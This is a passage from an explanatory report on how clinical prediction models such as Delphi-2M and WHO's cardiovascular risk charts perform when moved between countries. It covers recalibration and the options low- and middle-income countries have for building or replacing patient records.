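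The agreement is notable because the two countries' hospital records differ considerably. Austria has about three times as many hospital beds per person as Denmark, and hospitals diagnosed high blood pressure and related diseases in 14.2% of the Austrians studied and 6.8% of the Danes. The Danes with these conditions were probably seeing family doctors instead. But nearly everyone in both countries can see a doctor somewhere. In the surveys of 44 LMICs, 61% of adults with high blood pressure had no diagnosis, so a cluster of people with the condition would be missing most of its members. Einsiedler and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in LMICs.

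A model for a single disease lost much more accuracy when it was used in another country. In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on Danish registry records of 6.2 million patients, 23,985 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The model predicted who would be diagnosed within three years. Doctors usually find this cancer too late to cure it, so a list of high-risk patients to scan could save lives. The researchers then ran the model on the records of about 3 million US military veterans, translating the diagnosis codes but changing nothing else. They also trained a new model on the veterans' records alone.

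| Model and patients | AUC | Cancers among the 1,000 highest-risk patients per million, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Danish model, Danish patients | 0.879 | 104.6 times |
| Danish model, US veterans | 0.710 | 57.4 times |
| Model trained on US veterans, US veterans | 0.775 | 80.4 times |

Denmark and the United States are both rich and use ICD codes, but the two sets of records look very different. The typical Dane in the data had 22 diagnosis codes over 23 years, while the typical American veteran had 188 over 12 years, and 86% of the veterans were men. Placido and colleagues suggest that the two health systems differ in how often doctors enter codes, how ill people feel before they seek care and how billing affects coding. Veterans also enter and leave their health system, whereas nearly all Danes stay in theirs.

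Retraining on veterans' records alone recovered 0.065 of the 0.169 that the AUC had lost. The rest of the gap may remain because the retrained model had about a sixth as many cancers to learn from, or because veterans' cancers are harder to predict from their records. It is therefore fairer to compare a transferred model with the best model that local data could support than only with its own score where it was trained. By that standard, the Danish model's AUC was 0.065 too low.

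The unchanged Danish model was still useful, since its 1,000 highest-risk patients had 57 times as many cancers as 1,000 patients picked at random. Placido and colleagues conclude that a health system too small to train its own model might benefit from someone else's, depending on how it performs in a local test, and that testing takes less data than training. The US researchers had enough data to train a later model on the veterans' own diagnoses and prescriptions, with 19,426 cancer patients and about 15.9 million others (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025, *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*).

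Models can lose accuracy even between hospitals in the same country or city. *TWICE* (2026) describes a model that forecasts what will happen to patients in intensive care. Its average AUC across 17 tasks was 0.830 on patients of Mass General Brigham in Boston, but 0.737 on MIMIC-IV, a database from another Boston hospital, and 0.763 on eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. The best conventional model fell by about as much, from 0.829 to 0.741 and 0.734, so the most likely cause is a difference between the databases.

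Models trained on medical images from one country do not always work in another either. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten published model designs on images from British hospitals. The models did about as well as radiologists on other British patients but poorly on 852 images from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The Spanish images all came from one type of scanner and had already been cropped and selected by hand. A model that fails in a poor country may therefore be failing for reasons that would also make it fail in a rich one.

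### A British model in two Vietnamese hospitals

The fullest test between a rich and a poorer country is *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Oxford and from hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi, used a tool that screens patients for COVID-19 from the vital signs and blood tests taken when they arrive at hospital. In Britain the tool could give an answer hours before a laboratory test. Its developers had trained it at Oxford's hospitals on 701 patients with COVID-19 and a selection from 114,957 visits from before the pandemic, when nobody could have had the disease.

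For a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues limited the model to measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also recorded. This lowered its AUC by 5 to 10 points in Britain, where it scored between 0.76 and 0.82 at four hospital groups. In Vietnam, the neural-network version scored 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, barely better than guessing. At the cut-off chosen in Britain, it wrongly flagged about 86% of patients without COVID-19 in Ho Chi Minh City and 84% in Hanoi.

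The researchers then tried transfer learning, in which they took the network trained on British data and trained it further on a smaller number of Vietnamese patients. They kept 60% of each hospital's patients for testing, which left at most about 730 patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 640 in Hanoi for training. They also trained models from scratch on these patients alone.

| Model | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUC in Hanoi |
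|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| British model, further trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| British model, further trained in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Trained from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained from scratch in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

A model trained from scratch on a few hundred patients in Ho Chi Minh City outperformed the imported British model at both Vietnamese hospitals. Training the British model further on the Ho Chi Minh City patients worked better still in that city, scoring 0.707 compared with 0.664 for the model trained from scratch, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In Hanoi, the difference between the further-trained model and the one built from scratch there could be due to chance. Training in one Vietnamese hospital also helped in the other, which suggests that a country might need good data from only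 some of its hospitals.

Yang and colleagues also used values from similar British patients to fill in measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals had not recorded. The unchanged model's scores rose only to 0.590 and 0.522. The filled-in values reflect British patterns, so they are a poor substitute for the missing blood tests.

### Why the British model failed in Vietnam

The hospitals differed in more than their countries' income, so these results don't prove that models from rich countries fail in poorer ones. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at specialist infectious disease hospitals that took the most severe COVID-19 cases, and 74.7% of those in Ho Chi Minh City and 65.4% of those in Hanoi had the disease. The British patients were ordinary emergency arrivals, and 4% to 12% of them had it.

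The AUC measures how well a model tells patients with a disease from patients without it. The share of patients who have the disease does not itself change the AUC, but the conditions of the other patients do. In Oxford, a patient without COVID-19 might have a broken leg, and his blood tests would look quite unlike those of someone with a lung infection. In Ho Chi Minh City, a patient without COVID-19 was often critically ill with bacterial pneumonia, which Yang and colleagues point out is much harder to tell from COVID-19 than a fracture is. A British model would probably also have struggled in a British intensive care unit full of patients with infectious diseases.

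The models trained in Vietnam support this explanation. None scored as well there as the British model did in Britain, and the best, which also used the filled-in measurements, reached only 0.727. That could be because the task was harder, there were too few patients or the data contained errors. The lowest haemoglobin value was 11 grams per litre, which is barely survivable and may be a reading in grams per decilitre entered without conversion. The researchers kept such values because a tool in everyday use would have to handle them.

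Only the performance gap between the imported model and the local ones can fairly be attributed to moving the model to Vietnam. That gap is roughly 0.09 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.12 to 0.15 in Hanoi, which is larger than the Danish pancreatic cancer model's shortfall among veterans but of the same order. To find out how much of the gap is due to national income, researchers would have to test the British model in a general hospital in Vietnam or in an infectious-disease hospital in Britain.

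*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate some of these explanations without a new hospital. A neural network is trained to compress and reconstruct the original patients' data. It reconstructs unfamiliar patients' data badly, so the size of its error shows how much a new patient differs from the original ones. Researchers can then test the prediction model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. In a test on Dutch data about deaths after heart-valve replacement, some models that performed poorly overall did as well in certain groups as they had on the original patients, while others that seemed acceptable overall did badly in particular groups. In Vietnam, the method could show whether the British model worked for the patients who most resembled Oxford's.

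The Vietnamese study is limited evidence about models that predict disease trajectories. The COVID-19 model used measurements from a single admission to identify a disease the patient already had, whereas Delphi-2M uses a lifetime of diagnoses to predict future diseases. Blood tests measure the body fairly directly, even when machines and units differ, but diagnosis codes also depend on access to care and coding habits. A trajectory model could therefore lose more accuracy in Vietnam than the COVID-19 model did, especially since Delphi-2M already treats missing British records as medical information. It could also lose less, because diabetes damages arteries over many years in both Britain and Vietnam, but no test has compared the two models' losses.

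### Why ranking can survive a move when calibration fails

Many prediction models start from a baseline risk and add a weight for each risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure. When such a model is used in another country, the weights may still be right while the baseline is wrong. If smoking doubles the odds of a heart attack in both Denmark and Malawi, a Danish model will correctly rank a Malawian smoker above a similar non-smoker. But if heart attacks are less common in Malawi for other reasons, the model will overestimate the risk for both. Its AUC will look fine, but its calibration will be poor. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested one lung-disease model in several regions and periods and found that its ranking stayed steady while its calibration shifted.

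Moving the baseline is called recalibration. Suppose an imported model predicts an average ten-year heart-attack risk of 10% for the adults of some district, but only 4% of them have a heart attack. Subtracting six percentage points from everyone would not work, because people with a predicted risk of 5% would end up below zero. Statisticians instead use the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and take the natural logarithm. The calculation has four steps:

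1. The log-odds of the predicted average are ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20.
2. The log-odds of the true average are ln(0.04 / 0.96) = −3.18.
3. The correction is the difference between them, −0.98.
4. For a person with a predicted risk of 20%, the log-odds are ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39. Adding the correction gives −2.37, which converts back to a risk of about 8.6%.

Adding −0.98 to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by 0.375, so it is easy to apply to everyone:

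| Predicted risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 40% | 20.0% |

The correction doesn't change the AUC, but it can change who gets treated. If the local clinic gives preventive drugs to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the person given a 20% risk by the uncorrected model would receive them, even though their real risk is 8.6%. Where drugs are scarce, someone at higher risk might then go without. The correction is slightly approximate because the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. In practice, a computer adjusts the shift until the average prediction equals the observed rate.

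### Which counts the correction needs

To calculate the shift, a health ministry needs the average predicted risk in the population and the true rate of the disease. It can calculate the average predicted risk from people's ages, smoking habits and blood pressure, which a household survey can measure. For the disease rate, it needs a count of new cases in a population of known size over a known period. It doesn't have to link people's survey answers to their later heart attacks. A country can therefore recalibrate a model with far less data than it would need to train one.

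The count still has to be large enough for the correction to be reliable. If 40 of 1,000 people have a heart attack, chance alone could easily have produced anything from 28 to 52. The corrected risk for the person originally at 20% could then be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. With 100 people and four heart attacks, the correction would be little more than a guess.

A country that cannot count new cases of a disease may be able to estimate them from deaths. *Derivation, internal validation, and recalibration of a cardiovascular risk score*, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, divided death rates from heart disease and stroke by the share of cases that are fatal. For example, if 20 of every 10,000 people die of a heart attack each year, and 40% of heart attacks are fatal, then about 50 of every 10,000 people have one each year. This method depends on reliable data on causes of death,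 which WHO does not receive for most of the world's deaths.

Shifting the baseline does not help if the risk factors have different effects. For example, the model's predictions may be too spread out, so that they are too low for the people at least risk and too high for those at most risk. Researchers can correct this by multiplying every log-odds by a number, the slope, before adding the shift. But estimating the slope takes individual records, because researchers have to know what happened to people with high predictions and to people with low ones. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* compared both corrections for two models that predict which children in poorly resourced hospitals will die, and the researchers needed each child's risk factors and outcome. *ACCEPT 3.0*, a model for flare-ups of lung disease, has a separate baseline for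 each country and one slope for all of them, so a country with few records would use the slope estimated from the others.

*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that effective treatment lowers the number of cases, so the observed rate falls below what it would have been if nobody had been treated. Recalibration corrects for this well if treatment reduces everyone's risk in the same proportion, but badly if treatment goes to particular people. For example, if only wealthy patients in the capital take blood pressure drugs, a single national correction would overestimate their risk and underestimate the risk of untreated villagers.

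### WHO's heart-risk charts

WHO has used this kind of correction for most of the world. Its charts estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol, and a nurse can read them without a computer. A simpler version for clinics without a laboratory replaces diabetes and cholesterol with body mass index.

In *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019) derived the weights for the risk factors from 376,177 people in 85 long-term studies. Of these people, 66% lived in Europe, 23% in North America, and most of the rest in Japan or Australia. The team then adjusted the baseline for each of 21 world regions, using estimates of local rates of heart attack and stroke by age and sex and of average risk factor levels. After this adjustment, a 60-year-old male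 smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg, a cholesterol level of 5 mmol/L and no diabetes has a ten-year risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia.

The WHO model still seems to rank people by risk when it is used in other countries. In 19 other studies with 1.1 million people, some of them in China, Thailand and Iran, its C index, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, ranged from 0.685 to 0.833. New models built directly from studies in Asia and the Pacific ranked people there almost exactly as well as the WHO model did. None of the 19 studies took place in Africa.

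The evidence on calibration is weaker. Kaptoge and colleagues compared the predictions for each region with the same regional estimates they had used to make the correction, so good agreement was almost guaranteed. Only in New Zealand could they check calibration independently against a nationally representative group. They say that the ideal data, large national studies that follow people for years, do not yet exist for most LMICs. They also say that the regional estimates often contain no measurements from the country itself, in which case the chart is corrected with a statistical model's estimate of the local rate.

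China is one of the few low- and middle-income countries with the data to check these models. *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applied the simpler version of WHO's model to 412,225 adults who had been followed for a median of 11 years. WHO's version for East Asia predicted too little disease in eight of the ten regions. It predicted 19% as many cases as occurred among women and 54% as many among men. After the researchers recalibrated the model separately for each region, those figures rose to 103% and 109%.

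Within each region, recalibration hardly changed how the model ranked people by risk, improving the C index by at most 0.007. But across the whole group, the C index for women rose from 0.674 to 0.749, because the recalibrated model predicted higher risks for people in regions with more disease. A single model for all of China had missed those regional differences. The ten-year risk of stroke was above 30% in Nangang, a northern district, and below 10% in Wuzhong, near Shanghai.

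*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on how local a correction should be, and suggests that patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. Correcting for a smaller area gives a better fit but leaves fewer cases to count, and a district hospital that counts four strokes a year has too few to estimate its own baseline risk.

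An earlier Chinese study of 29,337 people found instead that WHO's model predicted too much disease. Yang, Ding and colleagues think that different definitions explain part of the disagreement, since their own count included angina and a wider range of strokes. Two careful studies in one country, both with years of follow-up, could therefore lead a ministry to correct the same model in opposite directions. *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations* (2026) compared three countries' equations on 9,532 Chinese adults to find the one whose predictions fitted best. A country can do this with one modest study and no new model.

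### How rarely anyone checks

Most published models have had no such scrutiny. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods* (2026) covers 64 studies from 2018 to 2025 that used electronic health records for prediction, with LMICs as its main interest and rich countries as a point of reference:

| Feature of the study | Studies | Share of the 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in high-income countries | 44 | 68.8% |
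| Only in LMICs | 12 | 18.8% |
| Mixed or several settings | 8 | 12.5% |
| Tested the model on outside data (external validation) | 5 | 7.8% |
| Checked calibration | 4 | 6.2% |

There were only five external validations in total, so most of the 12 LMIC studies had none. The rich-country studies were chosen for comparison, so the first three rows do not show how research is distributed worldwide. The last two rows are more informative because they show what researchers neglect even where records are plentiful. The usual measure was the AUC, which cannot reveal a wrong baseline risk, the error most likely to occur when a model moves between countries. A health ministry that saw only the WHO model's AUC in China would not know that the model had missed four in five cases among women.

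### What a country without records can do with an imported model

The amount of local data a country needs depends on what it wants to do with the model. The figures below are rough, and come from the studies in Vietnam, China and the United States:

| Local data | What they make possible |
|---|---|
| None | Running the model, if someone can supply the patient's history |
| Reliable counts of new cases, and a survey of risk factors | Correcting the average predicted risk |
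| Several hundred to a few thousand patients with known outcomes | Testing the ranking, correcting the spread of predictions and training the model further |
| Millions of linked histories | Training a model from scratch for a rare disease |

Many hospitals could do the test in the third row for a model that makes a quick diagnosis. The 1,820 patients in Ho Chi Minh City were enough to show beyond reasonable doubt that the British COVID-19 model did not work there. A model that predicts disease years ahead is much harder to test, because researchers need linked records that run for years, as they do for training. For a rare disease they also need a great many patients, because hardly any of a few thousand people will get pancreatic cancer within three years.

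Correcting a model like Delphi-2M would take more data than correcting WHO's charts, which cover only heart attacks and strokes. Delphi-2M predicts 1,256 diagnoses, and its estimate for each could be too high or too low by a different amount, so a country that wanted to correct them all would need the rate of each disease at each age. Even the Danish test, which covered 1.93 million people, left out diseases with fewer than 25 new cases in a year. A health ministry could reasonably start with the few diseases that cause most deaths, roughly as WHO did.

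Correcting a model with inaccurate counts can make its predictions worse than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose that heart attacks in the district from the worked example went unrecorded about as often as newborn deaths in Tanzania's routine reports, so that the true rate was 4% but the reports showed 1%. If a ministry adjusted the model to match the reports, the person with a predicted risk of 20% would get a corrected risk of 2.2% instead of 8.6%. The imported model overestimated the risk by a factor of about two, and the corrected model would underestimate it by a factor of about four. Patients who needed treatment would appear to be safe, and comparing the model with the official figures would not reveal the error.

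Outcome codes can be wrong in rich countries too, but those countries often have a second source to check them against. In a study by Placido and colleagues, only 32.4% of the US veterans with a pancreatic cancer code in their hospital records also appeared in the veterans' cancer registry. The other codes may have been errors, or entries for a check-up that found nothing. The researchers could spot the problem and exclude the doubtful patients because trained staff had built the registry separately. Without it, they would have trained and tested their model largely on people whose cancer nobody had confirmed.

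A country without reliable records cannot replicate a foreign result. Success in Denmark or failure in an intensive care unit in Hanoi is weak evidence of how well a model would work in Malawi. If a hospital in Malawi installed Delphi-2M, it would get a plausible percentage for every patient whether the model was right or wrong. The hospital would need to know what had happened to its patients to show that the model was wrong, and it would need counts of disease to correct it.

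## Whether the missing records can be created or replaced

A hospital in Malawi without usable patient records could start keeping them now or look for existing data to use instead. New software can turn handwriting and speech into data, and some middle-income countries already link records on millions of people. But a hospital that starts today still has to wait years for long patient histories.

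### Machine-readable forms in eight Kenyan hospitals

A hospital can keep its paper forms and create electronic records by scanning them. Tuti, Okech and colleagues (*Using a novel hybrid AI-based paper-to-digital pipeline*, 2026) tried this in the newborn units of eight Kenyan hospitals between November 2024 and May 2025. They first worked with nurses, doctors and records officers to redesign three ordinary forms: the transfer form from the maternity unit, the admission record and the discharge summary. The new versions had a fixed layout and printed reference marks so software could find each field on a scan.

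Clinicians filled in the forms by hand, as before. After a baby left, a records officer scanned the pages on a machine costing about $150 and uploaded them. The software cut out each field, and a neural network detected ticked boxes and identified handwritten characters. The network had already been trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and the researchers trained it further on the Kenyan scans. They tested it by training on seven hospitals and checking the results on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on every hospital.

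The units admitted 7,118 babies, of whom 91% had at least one of the new forms in their file. The software had an F1 score of 98.9% for tick boxes. F1 combines the share of boxes the software marked as ticked that really were with the share of ticked boxes it found. The software read 95.7% of handwritten entries exactly right, but these were short entries, such as a weight or a blood sugar result, which are much easier to read than a doctor's notes.

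The researchers also compared the software with records officers who typed in the data themselves:

| | Records officers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per document | 7 minutes | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| Documents that needed correction | 83.9% | 32.8% |
| Typical number of fields to correct in those documents | 2 | 2 |

The paper gives the saving in staff time as 50% in its summary and about 36% in its discussion. The times in the table support the lower figure, but they come from different exercises. Sixteen records officers did the typing in workshops, while the software processed a separate sample of 600 records.

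Poor scans were a bigger problem than misread handwriting. The researchers had to reject 5,004 of the 17,074 forms the hospitals scanned (29%). Of the rejected scans, 84% were discharge summaries, because staff had scanned carbon copies that even people could barely read. Clinicians had used only 5,245 discharge summaries, so the researchers lost about four in five. The discharge summary normally contains the final diagnosis, which a prediction model needs most. At most 1,045 of the 7,118 admissions, or about one in seven, had a usable scan of the discharge summary.

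This fault looks fixable, for example by photographing the original page with a phone. Missing entries are harder to fix. Clinicians had filled in more than 70% of the fields for personal details and symptoms, but only 50% to 80% of those for vital signs and treatments.

### What scanning leaves out

Each record in the Kenyan study covers one newborn's stay in one unit. A newborn has almost no medical history, and the study did not link babies' records to later admissions. To build disease trajectories, hospitals would have to extend the forms to adult wards, put a permanent patient number on every page and keep collecting records for years. Kenya was still working on its national patient identifier in 2023. The software also depends on the redesigned forms, so it would not recover the histories in older files. If every Kenyan hospital started in 2027, the first ten-year histories would be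 complete in 2037.

Tuti and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use scanning to compare death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were, or to track how doctors use antibiotics. They do not propose it as a way to build trajectory models, and they expect hospitals to need it less as electronic records spread. The uses they suggest require data on individual patients, which the monthly totals in DHIS2 leave out, but not a lifetime of diagnoses.

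The cost is fairly low because the software is free and the main expense is paying records officers. Even so, the researchers could afford to include only eight of the 21 hospitals in their network. Recognising tick boxes took about 400 training records and handwriting took many more, so a hospital with different forms would need to collect its own examples.

### Linked records that already exist

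Unlike Kenya, South Africa's Western Cape has linked its patient records. The provincial health data centre joins all public-sector medical records through a single patient number, according to *A model-based approach to estimating the prevalence of disease combinations* (Johnson, Kassanjee and colleagues, 2024). The data include disease registers, pharmacy records and laboratory results. South African hospitals rarely code diagnoses, but a regular prescription for insulin shows that a patient has diabetes even without a code.

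Johnson and colleagues used the database only to count which long-term conditions people aged 15 and over had by January 2022, without using the order in which the conditions appeared. Their analysis, which also drew on 20 other South African datasets, shows why local records are valuable. In rich countries, people with HIV tend to have more chronic diseases, such as diabetes, than other people. In South Africa, Johnson and colleagues found either no association between HIV and these diseases or a negative one. About 18% of South Africans over 15 have HIV, and a model that had learned the rich-country pattern could overestimate their risk of chronic disease.

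Brazil has linked records on a much larger scale. The 100 Million Brazilian Cohort starts from the national register of families who apply for social benefits, so it covers mainly poorer people, whom hospital databases elsewhere tend to miss. Researchers match the people on the register to records of births, deaths, hospital admissions and certain infections, using details such as name, date of birth and mother's name.

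Researchers do not seem to have published a disease-trajectory model based on the Brazilian cohort. *Trajectory of Multiple Chronic Conditions and Associated Factors Among Noninstitutionalized Adults*, a study of older people in southern Brazil, calls knowledge of how illnesses accumulate in the country "incipient". Hone, Stokes and colleagues (2021), in *Racial and socioeconomic disparities in multimorbidity and associated healthcare utilisation and outcomes*, analysed three million Brazilians, but only at a single point in time. Brazil therefore seems to lack researchers who have used the data for this purpose more than it lacks the data.

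India's government launched the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission nationally in 2021. The programme gives people a health account number that they can use to link their records at different hospitals. The number can link only records that hospitals already keep on computers, and it does not recover missing records of earlier illnesses.

In *Multimorbidity among adult Indians*, Gupta, Mohan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how often Indian adults with at most one chronic disease go on to have two or more. They found no Indian study that had done so, so they based their sample size on a Malaysian rate. They planned to follow 12,229 people aged 40 or over in Delhi and Chennai and ask them about 21 conditions. The paper is a protocol without results, and the study covers two large cities in a country where most people live in villages.

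Demographic surveillance sites give poorer countries a smaller source of long-term data. Fieldworkers regularly visit every household in a defined area and record births, deaths and moves. When someone has died, they ask the relatives about the final illness, and researchers infer a probable cause of death. The sites record deaths at home, which hospital records miss, and show when a person has left the area. In Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, researchers link these household records to admissions at the county hospital.

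A surveillance site typically covers tens or hundreds of thousands of people, which is too few to train a model of a thousand diseases but probably enough to test an imported model's predictions for the most common ones. Sites are small and sometimes have better care than the surrounding area because of the research, so a model that worked there might still fail elsewhere in the country.

### Disease trajectories from Chinese hospitals

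China has gone further than most LMICs in using hospital records to study sequences of disease. Sichuan province, for example, has a database of discharge reports from all 534 of its secondary hospitals and 144 tertiary hospitals. The database links each patient's stays, according to *Age- and Sex-Specific Differences in Multimorbidity Patterns and Temporal Trends*, which used it to map which diseases occur together. *Network analytics and machine learning for predicting length of stay* describes 10.7 million discharge records from 2015 to 2019 for the Sichuan city of Chengdu. Each record has a main diagnosis, up to 15 others and a mark showing whether the patient already had the disease on arrival.

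Even in a large set of hospital records, only a small share may follow the same patient over several visits. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of disease comorbidity patterns in a large-scale China population*, had 8,572,137 discharge records from 453 hospitals. Keeping only patients with at least two hospital stays left 427,939 visits, about 5%. They used each patient's earlier diagnoses to predict whether a later visit would include high blood pressure or a psychiatric disease. The best of four methods had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.68.

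Those scores are close to what a program would get without learning anything. The researchers tested on equal numbers of people with and without the disease. A program that predicted the disease for everyone would find every case and be right half the time, so its F1 score would be:

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The models learned a little, since about 60% of their positive predictions were right, compared with 50% for guessing. But the data contained only diagnosis codes and the order of visits, and a method like Delphi-2M depends heavily on ages and dates.

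Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a method much closer to the Danish one in *Temporal Patterns of Multimorbidity Progression Among Inpatients With a Recorded Hypertension Diagnosis*. From 300,241 admissions to six hospitals in three rural counties of Henan province between 2019 and 2023, they selected 34,099 patients who had been admitted at least twice and had a diagnosis of high blood pressure. For each patient, they paired diseases first recorded at one admission with those first recorded at the next. They kept the pairs that occurred together more often than chance would predict and usually came in the same order. These pairs formed a network of 250 diseases joined by 1,512 transitions.

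Among men, the main path ran directly from high blood pressure to stroke, while among women narrowed heart arteries came first. Type 2 diabetes connected heart disease with damage to the kidneys, nerves and eyes. These findings are plausible, and they come from the kind of rural hospital that rarely supplies data for AI research.

To test how much of the network could be due to chance, Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of each patient's diagnoses 1,000 times. The shuffled data still produced 134 transitions on average, which suggests that about 9% of the original 1,512 could be false. When they drew new samples from the patients, only 682 transitions appeared in at least 95% of the samples. The Danish researchers used a far stricter threshold, but they had 6.2 million patients.

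The typical gap between a patient's first and last admission in the analysis was about two years, and 80% of patients had only two points in time to compare. Some of the published chains contain seven diseases, so few patients can have followed one from beginning to end, and most of the links must come from different people.

The study also left out everyone with a single admission, including patients who died during it or could not afford to return. Someone who had had diabetes for ten years might have it first coded at the second admission, and the method would then treat it as new. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their results as the order in which hospitals recorded diagnoses.

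In *The trajectories of cardiometabolic multimorbidity associate with mortality risk*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) followed adults in Guangdong province through linked hospital and death records. Linking the two addresses a weakness of the Henan data, in which a patient who stops appearing may be well or dead.

Some researchers in low- and middle-income countries have turned to British data. *Mapping multimorbidity progression among 190 diseases* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces how these diseases lead to one another in 502,413 UK Biobank participants. Most of the team work at Chinese institutions, and it also included researchers from Brazil and Peru. UK Biobank, which is open to researchers abroad, gave them an average of 12.7 years of follow-up and information on smoking and income.

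A registered study, NCT07375303, may produce a Chinese counterpart to Delphi-2M. It takes place at a single site, Beijing Friendship Hospital, according to a copy of the registry entry published by Syfrah (2026). It is due to use the records of 380,000 people who had at least two health check-ups there between June 2007 and August 2025. Its planned measures closely resemble those for Delphi-2M, including the accuracy of next-diagnosis predictions, predictions up to ten years ahead and simulated futures from the age of 60. The main results are due in August 2028.

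The project has 18 years of data and almost as many people as Delphi-2M's training set, so it could show whether the approach works in a middle-income country. Its results would apply much less to rural China, and even less to Malawi, because people who have repeated check-ups at a hospital in the capital are probably healthier and richer than most Chinese people. The study also excludes anyone who already had a severe disease when they joined.

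### Surveys instead of hospital records

A survey that returns to the same people can replace some of what hospital records provide. China's national survey of health and retirement has followed its participants since 2011. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and trajectory of multimorbidity patterns among older people in China*, used its five rounds up to 2020 to track 2,798 people aged 60 or over who had several of 14 conditions. *Trajectories network analysis of chronic diseases among middle-aged and older adults* used the same survey to build chains of three diseases, with the typical time between diagnoses.

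The survey reaches people whether or not they go to hospital, so it avoids much of the bias in hospital records. But participants can report only diseases they have been diagnosed with, and the survey covers 14 conditions, far fewer than the 1,256 that Delphi-2M covers. The samples are also too small for rare diseases.

Johnson and colleagues offer another way to work with incomplete data. They combine national surveys, which show how common each disease is, with smaller studies that show how strongly two diseases go together. Suppose that, of 1,000 adults, 300 have high blood pressure and 100 have diabetes. Smaller studies put the odds ratio at 4, meaning that the odds of having diabetes are four times as high among people with high blood pressure as among others. If x people have both diseases, then:

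4 = x × (600 + x) / ((300 − x) × (100 − x))

The solution is that about 59 of the 1,000 people have both diseases, compared with 30 if the diseases were unrelated. This method doesn't require a database that links all 1,000 people. Johnson and colleagues used it for ten conditions and estimated that 7.5% of South Africans aged 15 and over have both high blood pressure and diabetes.

A health ministry could use such estimates to decide which diseases a clinic should check for together. The calculation does not show which disease came first or how much later the other followed, so it cannot replace a disease trajectory. It also depends on old surveys. The national figure for arthritis, for example, dates from 2003.

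### Synthetic patients

A trained model can generate health histories for people who never existed. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate complete histories from birth, then trained a new copy of the model on these synthetic histories alone. The new copy had an average AUC of 0.74 on real UK Biobank participants, compared with 0.76 for the original. The synthetic histories were no more similar to those in the training data than other real people's histories were, which suggests that they revealed little about any individual.

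The owners of a protected database could release synthetic patients to researchers abroad, which could give a team in Malawi millions of histories to work with. But the synthetic patients would resemble British volunteers. UK Biobank's participants are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and Delphi-2M, which was trained on their records, learned the gaps in those records as well as the diseases. A model trained on its output would probably have the same faults. The synthetic data cannot include a disease that is missing from the original data, and it would reflect the relationship between HIV and diabetes in British patients.

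The AUC of 0.74 measures how well synthetic data replace British data for predicting disease in British people, so it does not show that they can replace Malawian data. Synthetic data are probably most promising as a starting point for transfer learning with local patients. Starting from a British model clearly helped at one of the two Vietnamese hospitals, though that model was trained on real patient data.

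A country with a small but good database could also generate synthetic patients for foreign researchers while keeping the real records at home. This would help with privacy, but the synthetic data would contain no more information about the country's diseases than the real records do.

### Doctors' notes and spoken histories

LLMs could use records that exist only as ordinary text. Most of the South African hospital files from 2015 contained a discharge summary, but few of their diagnoses had a code. If an LLM could assign codes from the summaries, it could supply many of the missing ones. Shmatko and colleagues think future models might learn directly from written notes, without codes.

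Transcribing and coding the summaries could put many more diagnoses on record. Suppose software transcribes 90% of the summaries correctly and an LLM assigns the right code to 90% of those (both figures are invented). With a summary in 65% of files, the chance of recording each diagnosis would be 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 53%. Of 10,000 people with the same four diseases, about 770 would have all four on record, compared with at most five from the existing codes. This assumes that the hospitals can link every file to the right person and that the errors are independent.

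The Kenyan results do not show that software would reach 90% on such notes, because the Kenyan handwriting consisted of short entries in known places. A hospital could test this cheaply by having trained staff code a few hundred summaries and comparing their codes with the software's. It would need to check for consistent errors as well as the overall rate. An LLM that tended to choose the disease most common in its training text, for example, would make local patients look more like patients in rich countries than they are.

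Where there are no medical records, patients can describe their own histories. *Voice EHR* (Anibal, Huth and colleagues, 2025) presents an application that asks people to talk about their long-term conditions, their medicines and how their present illness developed. It also records their voice and breathing, because some diseases change them. A doctor can dictate the diagnosis and test results, and software turns the speech into text. The team included researchers in Vietnam, Indonesia, Rwanda, the United States and Britain.

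In an early experiment, LLMs consistently rated patients' spoken histories as at least as relevant to a health assessment as the same patients' answers to multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence, because the ratings do not show that the histories were accurate or that a doctor would make better decisions with them.

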